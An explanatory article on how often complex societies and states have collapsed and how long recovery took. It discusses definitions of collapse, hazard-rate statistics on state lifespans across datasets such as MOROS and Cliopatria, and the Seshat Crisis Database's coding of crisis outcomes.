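# How often complex societies have collapsed, and how long recovery took

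## What counts as a collapse, a recovery and a base rate?

Societal collapse is a large and fairly rapid loss of political organisation, often with a loss of people, cities, trade or skills as well. The best-known example is the end of the Roman Empire in western Europe in the fifth century AD. Others are the emptying of the Maya cities in the southern lowlands of Central America by about 900 and the destruction of the palaces of Mycenaean Greece around 1200 BC. Estimates of how often societies collapse and how long they take to recover depend heavily on what the researcher counts as a collapse, a recovery and a fair set of cases.

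### Four different events

The end of a state is the easiest of these events to date. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), Luke Kemp lists start and end dates for more than 440 states. He defines a state as a set of central institutions that extract resources by coercion from the people of a territory and impose rules on them. Each end date marks a state termination, which is a significant change in the state's form, function or sovereignty, whatever follows. That can mean the ruin of every institution or only a new ruling family. Rome's change from republic to empire counts, though the same city went on ruling the same provinces.

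When a regional society collapses, several states may fall together, and the towns, trade and writing that depended on them may disappear too. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Joseph Tainter (1988) distinguishes Britain, France and Spain from most of the ancient cases because those three lost their empires while their governments at home continued.

A large fall in population does not necessarily bring down a state or a society. The Black Death ravaged medieval Europe and Asia without overturning the social order, according to *Collapse?*, a *Science* article on the dispute over the term "collapse".

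A collapse leaves survivors, who may rebuild. If their descendants never regain the earlier level of population or technology, the collapse is unrecovered. Human extinction is a different outcome, the death of every human being, and history has no cases of it to count. The yearly rate at which dynasties fell does not measure the yearly risk to civilisation or to the species, because these are different events.

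### Collapse as a loss of complexity

Researchers usually start from Tainter's definition, under which a society has collapsed when it shows a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Established" means that the society had been at that level, or building towards it, for more than one or two generations. This excludes Charlemagne's Carolingian Empire, which Tainter regards as a failed attempt at empire-building. "Rapid" means within a few decades at most. Tainter classes slower or smaller losses as weakness and decline.

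Complexity here is roughly the size of a society, the number of distinct parts and roles in it, and the arrangements that hold them together. A band of hunter-gatherers has at most a few dozen distinct social roles, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations. Tainter divides complexity into inequality, meaning unequal access to wealth and position, and heterogeneity, meaning the number of different parts and how people are spread among them. When complexity falls, differences in rank narrow, specialists disappear, central control weakens, goods and information travel less, monumental building stops, and the territory under one government shrinks, though not every case shows all of these signs.

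Tainter treats complexity as a sliding scale, so village farmers who turn to mobile foraging have collapsed, as Rome did, and a full count would have to include them. He defines collapse in political terms, so he expects a sharp drop in population to go with it, as cause or consequence, but does not require one. He also avoids the word "civilisation" where he can, because scholars who used it tended to mean art and buildings that resembled their own.

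The test of speed is hard to apply to a whole region. Tainter's list includes the Classic Maya, whose cities failed one by one over more than a century, so a single city may meet the test of "a few decades" even though the region as a whole does not.

### Collapse or transformation?

The best-known objection comes from the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee in *Why We Question Collapse*, their introduction to the essay collection *Questioning Collapse* (2010). They prefer the term resilience, meaning a system's ability to absorb disturbance and keep its basic functions and structure. Governments can fall quickly while kinship and belief change slowly. They argue that collapse has rarely happened if it means the end of a social order and its people. Contributors to the volume point out that millions of Maya are alive today.

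In *Introducing Collapse* (2017), Guy Middleton, an archaeologist who specialises in Mycenaean Greece, criticises a news report that repeated the popular story of the Maya disappearing around 900. The scientists behind the story had described a disintegration that took two centuries, but their wording still suggested a terrible event, and Middleton wonders whether they pictured large numbers of Maya dying at once.

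Haldon, Chase and colleagues (2020), with Middleton among them, make the same case about Rome. Armies sacked cities and ravaged farmland, but at any given time the violence reached only a handful of population centres, and most people carried on much as before. By the time the western empire had faded away, most of its inhabitants had never lived under a fully functioning empire. The laments that shaped later views of Rome's fall came from a tiny literate elite. Haldon and colleagues would reserve the word "collapse" for cases that meet four conditions: (1) the institutions and relationships that gave the system its identity disappear; (2) they do so within years or decades; (3) the effects outlast the system's normal rhythms and are irreversible; and (4) the society loses much of its capital, which includes population, markets, knowledge and government. They call slower and more uneven change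 "transformation".

If a collapse must by definition be irreversible, no society can recover from one. People, towns and writing may come back, but as parts of a different system. Anyone who wants to measure recovery has to drop that condition or apply it only to the old political order.

Much of *Questioning Collapse* criticized the geographer Jared Diamond, whose *Collapse* (2005) had brought the subject to a mass audience. Diamond looks for a threshold between a brief economic downturn, which is plainly too little, and the death of everyone, which would exclude most accepted cases. In a reply to his critics, quoted in a 2010 review of the same title on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, he said it makes no sense to call a society resilient if most of its people vanish or if it "loses writing, state government and great art for centuries". Even if survivors eventually build a populous,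 complex society again, he thinks the first decline is big enough to count as a collapse.

Diamond has the stronger argument about what was lost. After the Mycenaean palaces burned, people in Greece stopped writing in Linear B, the script of the palace accounts, even though farming villages survived. The critics mostly accept such losses but deny that a people ended, and the Maya living today are strong evidence for their view. The reviewer at Savage Minds, who sides with the critics, also sees the dispute over resilience as more about interpretation than fact.

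Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo later proposed settling such cases by what happened to ordinary people. Their paper, *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, defines collapse as a hard-to-reverse loss of a society's collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its population. They note that if simplification were enough, the end of the colonial empires in the twentieth century would count as a collapse, though most people celebrate it. For the Maya, their test depends on whether the missing population died of hunger, disease and war or moved somewhere better. The question is sensible but difficult to answer for the distant past, because an empty house looks much the same either way.

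A list of collapses is of little use for statistics without some definition of collapse. Middleton's *Understanding Collapse* surveys 16 cases, and Tainter (2018) complained in a review that Middleton had taken whatever earlier writers called a collapse. Middleton acknowledges that two of the 16, the Moche of Peru and Angkor in Cambodia, seem not to have been collapses.

### Recovery of what, to what level, and where?

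Recovery is the return of a specific quantity to a specific earlier level. Anyone giving a recovery time therefore needs to say what returned, to what level, and where.

Suppose a river valley held 1,000,000 people at its height. Over the next century, its population slowly fell to 800,000. A sudden collapse then cut it to 600,000 and emptied the capital, a city of 100,000. Afterwards the population grew by 0.36% a year. People built a new city downstream and, much later, resettled the old capital.

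| What came back | To what level | Where | Years after the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 800,000, as on the eve of the collapse | Whole valley | 80 |
| Population | 1,000,000, the earlier peak | Whole valley | 142 |
| A large city | 100,000 people | Anywhere in the valley | 350 |
| The capital | 100,000 people | The original site | 800 |

All four rows describe the same history, so a writer can accurately quote 80 years to stress human toughness or 800 to stress fragility.

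Recovery can also be measured against the level the valley would have reached without the collapse. Suppose the population would have grown from 800,000 at the same 0.36% a year. The actual population then stays a quarter below that path forever, because two quantities growing at the same rate keep the same ratio. By that standard the valley never recovers, even though its population soon exceeds every earlier level.

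### Base rates and hazard rates

A base rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, which is the number of cases, or the total time, in which the event could have happened. Suppose a historian follows 20 states for a combined 4,000 years of existence, and 16 of them end. The rate is 80% per state (16 out of 20), or 0.4% per year of a state's existence (16 divided by 4,000). The yearly rate should include the years of the four surviving states. If they account for 1,000 of the 4,000 years, leaving them out inflates the rate to 0.53%.

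Catalogues of famous collapses cannot give a base rate, because they leave out the societies that did not collapse. Tainter's catalogue is also an incomplete list of collapses, since he stopped adding cases once they began to seem redundant. He supposed that hundreds or thousands more had happened in centralised societies without writing, of which archaeologists know only a small part.

The reference class is the set of past cases chosen for comparison, and the choice affects what a base rate measures. Kemp left out 30 polities because their statehood was unclear or their dates were too uncertain. They include the Maya, Minoan Crete and the Indus Valley civilisation, which are all on Tainter's list of collapses. There were good reasons to exclude them, but a rate calculated from the remaining states is a rate of state termination, and we can learn little from it about collapses like these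 three.

The yearly version of a base rate leads to the hazard rate, written h: the chance that something still in existence ends in the next year. If h is the same every year, the chance of lasting one year is 1 − h, and the chance of lasting t years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself t times. For small h this is very nearly

S(t) = exp(-ht)

where S(t) is the share of the original group still in existence after t years and exp is the exponential function. With h at 0.004, about 67% of states last a century and about 14% last five centuries. The average lifespan is 1/h, or 250 years. Half are gone after about 173 years, sooner than the average, because a few very long-lived states pull the average up.

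Lifespans that follow this curve have an exponential distribution, which means that a state's risk of ending doesn't change with age. A state that has stood for 300 years is as likely to survive the next century as a new one. If states wore out as people do, h would rise with age and very old states would be scarcer than the curve predicts. If they grew sturdier, h would fall.

The h of a group of states can also fall without any state becoming more stable. Suppose half of all new states have a constant yearly hazard of 1% and the other half 0.1%. The hazard for the whole group starts at 0.55% and drops to about 0.16% after 300 years, because by then most of the fragile states have ended. Estimates of h are also uncertain when they rest on few endings. Sixteen endings in 4,000 years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.23% to 0.65% a year, even if every date is correct.

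### How to count people who left no census

For most of the past nobody counted the population, so researchers use proxies, which are things they can measure that should rise and fall with the number of people.

The most widely applicable proxy is the sum of radiocarbon dates. Laboratories can date charcoal, seeds or bone from the decay of a radioactive form of carbon, and each result is a spread of possible years. Researchers add together hundreds or thousands of these spreads from one region, assuming that more people leave more datable rubbish. They then fit a smooth growth trend to the resulting curve and simulate many sets of dates that the trend could have produced. Periods when the real curve lies below nearly all of the simulated ones count as population downturns.

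The main source of error is that the curve depends on which samples archaeologists choose to date. If they radiocarbon-date many sites from a country's first farmers but use coins to date later sites, the curve will fall after the early farming period even if the population did not. Wiggles in the calibration curve, which converts radiocarbon ages into calendar years, can also create false peaks and dips.

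In a settlement survey, archaeologists walk a region, map the scatters of broken pottery, date each scatter by the pottery's style and measure its area. They then estimate the population by multiplying the area by an assumed number of people per hectare. The main problem is that the dates are imprecise. A style of pottery may last 200 years, so if ten villages each stood for only 50 of those years, the map shows all ten even though, on average, only two or three stood at once.

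The opposite mistake, overlooking people who stayed, is common after a collapse. The Past's *Collapse and decline* warns that archaeologists often date a place by its new buildings, which makes continued occupation hard to spot. Survivors in old cities usually put up few new buildings; Tainter describes them dividing great rooms with flimsy walls and moving on when a building gives way. The choice of measure also affects how severe a collapse appears. In southern Mesopotamia, in the millennium or so after the Third Dynasty of Ur fell around 2000 BC, the number of settlements fell by 40% and the settled area by 77%.

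Tax and census rolls record actual counts, but usually of households or taxpayers. Historians therefore multiply by a guess at household size, and guessing five people instead of four raises the population estimate by a quarter. Incomplete coverage causes a larger error. A government that is losing control stops registering people in the provinces it no longer holds, and people who can avoid the tax collector do so. The roll then shrinks whether the missing people died, moved away or stayed at home uncounted.

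## How long did states and empires last, and did their risk of ending rise with age?

The main lists of lifespans agree fairly well that states and empires lasted two to three centuries on average, and that most ended sooner. Researchers disagree about whether an old state was more likely to end in a given year than a young one. If age made no difference, a single hazard rate describes the risk to every state. The average lifespan alone can't show whether young states were safer than old ones.

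### Lists of lifespans

In the 1970s the political scientist Rein Taagepera measured the areas of empires on historical maps and tabulated how long each one lasted. In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman took 41 of these lifespans, all from empires between 3000 BC and AD 600, and found that they roughly follow an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. If so, an empire that had lasted 200 years was no more likely to end in the next year than one that had lasted 20. The 41 lifespans, listed in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, range from 30 years for the Yuen-Yuen, a people of the Central Asian steppe, to 1,000 years for Elam, in what is now south-western Iran, and half are 130 years or less. Arbesman acknowledged that more complicated equations fit the data better, but the exponential has only one parameter.

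A list four times as long gave a similar result. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) used 168 empires that the economists Gokmen, Vermeulen and Vézina had compiled for a study of trade. It counts as an empire any ruling polity with at least one subordinate polity. The mean lifespan was 298 years, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 310, and the median was 210. These figures are close to those of an exponential distribution with the same mean, which has a standard deviation of 298 and a median of 207.

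Ciliberti then ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between the observed and theoretical survival curves and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide. This probability, the p-value, was 0.71, far above the usual cutoff of 0.05 for rejecting a curve. Ciliberti calls the result strong evidence for an exponential curve, but concedes in a footnote that a high p-value shows only a lack of evidence against the exponential.

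Two other writers found that the risk of ending did not rise with age. In *The Lifespan of Civilizations*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg (2023) asked whether societies age or just have bad luck. Sivadas, who summarises a draft in *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, reports that Sandberg confirmed Arbesman's exponential result in several datasets. In *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, Harper analysed 87 civilisations from a list that Luke Kemp published in 2019, before building MOROS, and estimated a constant risk of 0.35% a year. Harper miscalculates the half-life as 82 years. At 0.35% a year, half of the civilisations would survive for about 198 years.

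The largest collection, *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025), digitally maps more than 1,600 political entities from 3400 BC to AD 2024. Of the nearly 700 that reached 100,000 square kilometres and lasted at least 50 years, most lasted a few centuries, as did most of the very largest. States grew much bigger after 500 BC without lasting longer, so size seems to have had little effect on how long they lasted.

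### From an average lifespan to a risk per century

With a constant hazard rate, the yearly risk is 1 divided by the mean lifespan. The chance of ending within a century is

1 − exp(−100 / mean lifespan in years)

A mean lifespan of 298 years corresponds to a yearly risk of ending of 0.34%, or about 29% per century. The risk per century is less than 100 times the yearly risk (34%) because each year's risk applies only to states that still exist.

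| List | Cases | Mean lifespan (years) | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taagepera's empires, analysed by Arbesman | 41 | 220 | 0.45% | 37% |
| Kemp's 2019 list, analysed by Harper | 87 | 286 (implied by the yearly risk) | 0.35% | 30% |
| Ciliberti | 168 | 298 | 0.34% | 29% |

The gap between 29% and 37% may be mostly due to chance. If lifespans are exponentially distributed, 41 cases with a mean of 220 years are compatible with a true risk of about 28% to 45% a century. For Ciliberti's 168 cases, the range is about 25% to 32%. Both ranges assume that each state ended independently of the others. Neighbouring states often fell together, as around the eastern Mediterranean at the end of the Bronze Age, so the real uncertainty is wider.

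The dating rules also differ. Elam lasts 1,000 years in Taagepera's table and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's list. Rome lasts 400 years in Taagepera's table, which dates its "adulthood" to about the start of the Christian era and evidently leaves out the centuries when the republic was growing. Omitting the early years of some empires should shorten the average.

None of these conversions holds if risk changes with age. Suppose a state's yearly risk of ending starts at 0.1%, climbs steadily to 0.5% by age 200 and stays there. The state then has an 18% chance of ending in its first century, a 33% chance in its second if it survives the first, and a 39% chance in each later century it reaches. Its mean lifespan is about 270 years, close to the averages in the table. A constant risk with the same mean lifespan would be 31% per century, which is far too high for a new state and too low for an old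 one.

### Evidence that states aged

The main evidence that states become more likely to end as they age comes from *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, including Kemp, 2023). The paper uses survival analysis, which compares the number of states that ended at each age with the number that had survived to that age. In this analysis, the risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off.

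Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that the analysis covered 324 MOROS states from 2000 BC to AD 1800 and 291 polities from Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists record the features of past societies. In both sets, the risk of ending rose with age and then levelled off. New states "appear to have some benefit of youth", the authors write, which fades over about 200 years.

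Even on this account, a state's risk of ending eventually stops rising, so a few states last far longer than the rest, whereas a person's risk of dying keeps doubling roughly every six or seven years, so few people live past 100, according to Washington State University, where one of the authors works. The university also reports a similar pattern in premodern Europe, the early civilisations of the Americas and China, where dynasties of the past two millennia rarely lasted more than 300 years.

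The result depends on how Kemp built MOROS. He began with three of Taagepera's surveys, Seshat, a four-volume *Encyclopedia of Empire* and the Correlates of War Project, which covers states after 1815. After removing duplicates, he and an assistant added 22 states, most of them Chinese dynasties and Korean kingdoms. To qualify, a state needed a governing apparatus that could impose rules, institutions that did not rely on a ruler's charisma, and continuous rule over more than one city. Kemp also considered how much experts agreed that it was a state.

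The start and end dates follow common expert opinion, but experts seldom define what they mean by the end of a state. Where sources disagreed, Kemp recorded both the earliest and the latest credible date. The Byzantine Empire, for example, could be said to have ended in 1204, when Crusaders took Constantinople and partitioned the empire, or in 1453, when the Ottomans took the city.

In the broadest version of MOROS, a change of ruling family is enough to end a state. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge describes a stricter version, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. A third version contains only the 59 empires that exceeded a million square kilometres. The centre advises researchers to run every analysis on all the versions, because the largest empires may have survived at a different rate from other states.

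Dynastic change does not seem to explain the rise in risk with age. In a 2024 BBC article, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, Kemp and his co-authors wrote that the trend remained when they excluded dynasties.

The 30 polities that Kemp excluded for unclear statehood or dates may matter more. They include the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Indus civilisation, Rapa Nui (Easter Island), Elam and Venice. Elam and Venice are among the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data. A state that lasted 2,000 years adds 200 years of survival to the record for states under 200 years old and 1,800 to the record for older ones. Leaving such states out makes the risk of ending look higher for old states than it was.

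### Why the studies disagree

Scheffer and colleagues also found a roughly constant risk after a state's second century, so the two sides agree about older states. This finding is better supported than either account of younger states. The two sides still disagree about whether new states really were safer or whether the lists leave out many that ended early.

Short-lived states are scarce even in the lists that others have used to argue for a constant risk. Only two of Taagepera's 41 empires lasted 50 years or less, whereas a constant risk with the same mean lifespan would produce eight or nine. Harper's 87 civilisations show the same shortage. The curve fitted to them starts at 107 and does not fall to 87 until an age of about 58 years.

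Some datasets exclude short-lived states by rule. With rare exceptions, Bennett and colleagues included only polities that lasted at least 50 years, and their earliest maps are often a century or more apart. If states faced a constant 0.34% risk of ending each year, about 15% would end before age 50, and a 50-year rule would exclude all of them.

A less strict filter can imitate ageing. Suppose every state faces a constant risk of 0.4% a year, but historians are more likely to record a state the longer it lasted. They record 39% of the states that lasted 50 years, 63% of those that lasted 100 and 86% of those that lasted 200, following the formula 1 − exp(−t/100), where t is the lifespan. Among the recorded states, the apparent risk then rises as follows:

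| Age of state (years) | True yearly risk | Apparent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40% | 0.19% |
| 100 | 0.40% | 0.28% |
| 200 | 0.40% | 0.36% |
| 300 | 0.40% | 0.39% |

In the example, the apparent risk of ending rises for two centuries and then levels off, much as Scheffer and colleagues found, even though no state's actual risk rises with age. The number of short-lived states missing from MOROS is unknown, so their absence may explain the finding, but this has not been shown.

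Ciliberti's list fits this explanation. It includes regimes that lasted only a few years, such as Queen Zenobia's Palmyrene kingdom in the third century AD, the First Mexican Empire, the Korean Empire and the Third Reich. The last three came after 1800, outside the period that Scheffer and colleagues studied, and by then even brief regimes left plenty of records. Modern regimes may also actually have failed young more often than ancient ones.

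Statistical method explains less of the disagreement. The standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value is valid only if the theoretical curve was fixed in advance. Ciliberti set the curve's mean to the mean of the same 168 lifespans, which pulls the curve towards the data and makes the p-value too high. Lilliefors published a corrected test in 1969. Ciliberti's p-value of 0.71 with 168 cases implies that the widest gap between the curves was about 5 percentage points. The uncorrected test rejects the exponential at a gap of about 10 points and the corrected test at about 8, so Ciliberti's data would still pass the corrected test.

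The number of cases matters more. In the invented example, where risk climbs from 0.1% to 0.5%, the survival curve differs from an exponential with the same mean by at most about 13 percentage points. The corrected test would usually detect that difference with 168 cases but miss it with 41, because with 41 it needs a gap of about 17 points. Arbesman's good fit is therefore weak evidence against ageing, and Ciliberti's is stronger evidence.

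Even so, a single test provides only weak evidence. *A Survey of Tests for Exponentiality with Application to Historic Data* (Nikitin, 2018) compared how efficiently different tests detect departures from an exponential distribution. Against one common form of rising risk, the Lilliefors test scored 0.61 and a test devised by Moran scored 0.94, so the Lilliefors test needs about 50% more cases to perform as well. Tests can also disagree about the same data. An earlier team had used one test to argue that the reigns of Roman emperors ended at random, regardless of how long the emperor had ruled. *Efficiency of Exponentiality Tests Based on a Special Property of Exponential Distribution* (2016) criticised the team for relying on a single test. When Nikitin later applied seven tests to the reigns of all 76 emperors, five rejected the exponential distribution and two did not.

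The results also depend on what counts as one state. Ciliberti describes the Roman and Byzantine Empires as "one long political entity", though they appear separately among the five longest-lived states, while each Chinese dynasty counts as a new state. Dividing Rome and Byzantium into 20 dynasties would add 18 or 19 endings without adding any years of history, and the mean for the whole list would fall from 298 years to just under 270. Merging the Chinese dynasties would raise it. Ciliberti thinks such choices matter little because the overall results are robust, which is about right for the average. The shape of the curve is more sensitive, because every division replaces one long lifespan with several short or medium ones.

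The agreement between MOROS and Seshat is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent datasets would be, because Seshat was one of Kemp's main sources. A better test would be to list every state, including the shortest-lived, in a region and period with good records, apply one definition of an ending, and see whether states were still less likely to end when young.

### What might make a state more fragile, or keep its risk constant

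Sandberg points out in *Do civilizations age* that most traditional explanations of decline, such as worn-out soil, increasingly complicated administration or moral decay, imply that risk grows with time. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, increasing complexity, growing inequality and extractive institutions, which let a ruling group take wealth from everyone else, could raise the risk. Their survival curves cannot show which of these, if any, did so.

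Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, turned the idea of growing complexity into an equation for an empire's territory:

dx/dt = r x (1 − exp(αt))

In this equation, x is the area, r sets the pace of expansion, t is years since the empire's peak (negative before it), and α is the rate at which the burden of administration grows. The bracket is positive before the peak, so the empire expands until the burden outweighs the gains and the territory starts to shrink. Roman and colleagues fitted this curve to fourteen empires, including the Mongol, British and Qing empires and Nazi Germany. For Britain, the fitted burden grows by about 7% a year. They compare this with the growth of the Colonial Service from roughly 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, which they estimate at 5–7% a year.

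The fit is weak evidence that age or administration brought the empires down. All fourteen had already declined, so a curve that has to rise and then fall was bound to fit them. Roman and colleagues also removed some abrupt drops from the data because they judged them to be probably quirks of record-keeping. One was the loss of 90% of the Portuguese Empire's area between 1820 and 1822, but Portugal did lose Brazil in 1822. Much of the growth in Britain's staff came after its empire reached its greatest extent around 1920, so it is unclear whether the administrative burden caused the empire to shrink.

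Ciliberti's figures on size do not show a long decline in most empires either. Ciliberti measured size crudely, by counting the modern countries that each empire overlapped. Empires that lasted less than 300 years typically grew to about one and a half times their starting size and stayed there until they ended. Only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably before they ended. Ciliberti infers that large empires usually fell to rare outside shocks, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. But size is a poor guide to internal health, because an empire could have lost revenue and loyalty for decades before it lost any land.

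*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022), a simulation study by James Bennett, the lead author of the Cliopatria paper, suggests why trouble might build up over about two centuries. In the model, a state's population grows until there are too few elite positions, and the state then breaks down from within. The first states take about 500 years to reach that point because they start with few people, while their successors start with more and last only about 200 years. Only 30% of the simulated states end this way, and neighbours annex the rest. But the largest empires all eventually break down from within, because few rivals are strong enough to invade them.

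Some archaeological evidence suggests a loss of resilience that lifespans alone would not show. Before a complex system changes abruptly, it often recovers more slowly from each disturbance, a pattern known as critical slowing down. *Resilience* reports that the Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and that each recovery was slower than the last. Four crises in one region are a small sample, and they cover a farming society over several cycles of growth and contraction, whereas the MOROS figures cover individual states from start to finish.

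Ciliberti and Harper both offer a plausible explanation for a constant risk, the Red Queen effect. Biologists named it after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. An empire may improve its army and tax system for 300 years, but its neighbours improve theirs too, so it is no safer than when it began.

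## How often did political breakdown bring mass death or a wider collapse?

A state could end while farms, towns and most families carried on under new rulers. To estimate how often something worse happened, researchers can use a list of 168 political crises and their effects on the population, compiled by a team linked to Seshat. About half the crises brought civil war, and around 5%, or only about eight, brought some kind of collapse. In several probable examples of collapse, many people seem to have moved away rather than died.

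### How researchers chose and coded the crises

Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) describe the list, called the Crisis Database (CrisisDB), in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*. They built it because earlier writers had drawn general lessons from a few famous cases, such as the fall of Rome. They define a crisis as a "period of high societal stress and risk of systemic dysfunction", when unrest or institutional failure seems to be increasing compared with the previous 50 years or so. This covers the French Revolution and the break-up of the Mughal Empire, but also Japan's Meiji Restoration of 1868, which modernised the country.

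FJehn's blog post *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (2024) summarises an early version of the study. The team found 250 cases by asking historians for suggestions and searching the literature, then dropped 82 for lack of data. The remaining 168 date from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century, with more from recent centuries, and involve anything from a city state to a global empire. Half lasted 22 years or less, but the longest lasted more than two centuries.

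For each crisis, coders answered a list of yes-or-no questions. Seshat's public table has 15 columns for damage, including population decline, population collapse, epidemic, uprising, civil war, fragmentation of the state, loss of the capital, conquest from outside and assassination of the ruler. Six more columns cover reforms, such as a wider right to vote.

*Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) measures the severity of a crisis by counting how many of 13 kinds of damage occurred, and *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) uses 15. Each kind adds one point, so the murder of a king counts as much as the loss of half the population. The columns of the public table add up to 5 for the American Civil War and 2 for the abandonment of Cahokia, a large Native American town near modern St Louis. A high score therefore means that many kinds of damage occurred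 together, not necessarily that many people died.

### How many crises had each outcome

FJehn reports that around 50% of the crises ended in some kind of civil war and only around 5% in some kind of collapse. The 5% presumably refers to population collapse, since no other outcome in the table has "collapse" in its name. Even if the 168 crises were a random sample of all crises, which they are not, eight cases would be compatible with a true share of roughly 2% to 9%.

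Hoyer and colleagues also found that the outcomes were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable. If so, knowing that a crisis led to civil war is little help in judging whether the population also collapsed. The finding can't hold for every pair of outcomes, since a population can't collapse without declining, but it is a good reason not to treat civil war as a sign of wider collapse.

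Some of the same researchers describe the results in grimmer terms in *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026), where they write that the great majority of crises led to mass death, broken institutions, civil war or the collapse of the whole society. Because this list combines a common outcome with a rare one, a reader could easily conclude that collapse was normal.

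Seshat's coding guide lets coders mark an outcome as present, absent, inferred present, inferred absent, or unknown. The first 16 of the 169 records in the public table show how coders use these options.

| Outcome | Present or inferred present | Unknown | Absent or inferred absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population decline | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Population collapse | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Fragmentation | 6 | 0 | 10 |
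| Civil war | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Epidemic | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conquest from outside | 1 | 3 | 12 |

These 16 records are not a fair sample. Eight of them concern societies in the Americas before Columbus, a far larger share than one would expect in a worldwide list. Those eight include all five population collapses and all five crises for which coders could not tell whether there was a civil war. The other eight crises occurred in places such as Rome, China, Spain and the United States.

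Part of this contrast may come from the kind of evidence available. Archaeologists can see that people stopped living somewhere, but they often can't tell whether two factions fought over the throne. Written sources record struggles for power much better than population sizes. A list with more archaeological cases would therefore probably show more population collapses and fewer civil wars, regardless of what actually happened.

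Unknowns also affect the severity scores. Cahokia has five among its 15 damage columns, so its true score could be anywhere from 2 to 7. The treatment of missing values in Seshat data has caused serious problems before. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) describes how *Nature* retracted a 2019 study that concluded complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. Critics showed that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the researchers had recoded them as absences. When the critics used only the observed data, the result reversed.

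### Did people die or move away?

The coding guide explains the abbreviations but sets no threshold for how many people a society must lose before a decline becomes a collapse. The table's notes on the five collapses give some idea of what coders had in mind:

- Cahokia's people seem to have spread out into the countryside, and archaeologists have no firm evidence of an epidemic.
- After Tiwanaku, a city and state near Lake Titicaca, broke up in the eleventh century, many people migrated south into Chile or took up a more mobile life. The note explicitly rejects the idea that they died out.
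- For the Hohokam, farmers in what is now Arizona, coders inferred a population collapse from abandoned sites.
- In the Copán valley, one part of the Maya region, the population fell from about 28,000 to about 15,000 by 900.
- In the Wari Empire of Peru, drought and violence around 650 drove people out of the region.

Three of these notes describe people leaving. The Copán figures show a loss of 46% but don't distinguish deaths from departures. So the 5% estimates how often places lost many of their people, and the share of crises in which a large part of the population died could be lower. A population collapse also did not always end the state. Seshat dates the end of the Wari empire to 999, more than three centuries after the collapse in its population.

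The coders also seem to have measured different areas in different cases. By about 1000, most people had left Monte Albán, the hilltop capital of a Zapotec state in southern Mexico, and its valley had split into 15 to 20 small polities that often fought one another. But the valley's total population kept growing and reached its highest level yet, so the coders marked no decline. If they had also counted the countryside around Cahokia, its collapse might look much smaller.

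Some entries are hard to reconcile under any coding rule. Coders marked no population decline for the plague that reached Constantinople in 542, though they noted an estimated 300,000 deaths in the city in the first year. But they marked a decline for Habsburg Spain, where plague killed an estimated 500,000 people at the end of the sixteenth century. Errors like these could raise or lower the overall shares.

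Mass death and the end of a state often came separately. The Taiping rebellion of 1850–1864, often described as the bloodiest civil war in history, did not overthrow China's Qing dynasty, which ruled until 1911. Famine, revolt and disease cut the population of some Ottoman provinces by half or more between the 1580s and 1630s, according to work that Hoyer and colleagues cite, but the empire survived. In France, more than 3 million people died during the religious wars of the late sixteenth century. The Valois dynasty fell, but a new royal family took over the same kingdom.

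When the regent Wang Mang took the Chinese throne from the Han in AD 9, the dynasty ended, but the coders found no population decline. Their record stops in that year, so it leaves out any losses in the fighting that overthrew Wang Mang in AD 23.

### Which crises did historians notice?

The 5% is a share of recorded crises, and the share of state terminations that were collapses could be higher or lower. Many of the 168 crises did not end a state. If only half did, and all eight collapses were in that half, collapses would make up nearly 10% of those terminations. But many other states ended through a quick conquest or a change of dynasty that would not be recorded as a crisis, and including those would lower the share.

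The list also does not give a rate per century. Seshat's 169 crisis records cover 153 polities, barely more than one each, while the databank describes the social complexity of 619. Large states that lasted for centuries usually had more than one crisis, so the list must omit many even for the polities it covers. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many years those polities went without a crisis.

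The preprint of *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes the 168 crises as "suggested by historians". Historians remember disasters better than near misses, so the list may overstate how often crises ended in collapse. Suppose that 1,000 societies came under serious strain. The population collapsed in 20 of them, civil war broke out in another 300, and the trouble passed in the remaining 680. If historians recorded all the population collapses, half the civil wars and one in 20 of the quiet cases, their list would have 204 crises. Almost 10% of those would be collapses, compared with 2% of all the societies under strain.

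The researchers knew about this problem and looked for near-crises. They included the Phoenician cities, which suffered none of the listed kinds of damage during the upheavals at the end of the Bronze Age, and a largely non-violent rivalry between ruling families in eighth-century Java. FJehn still suspects that very minor crises are under-represented, because few people record events in which almost nothing happened.

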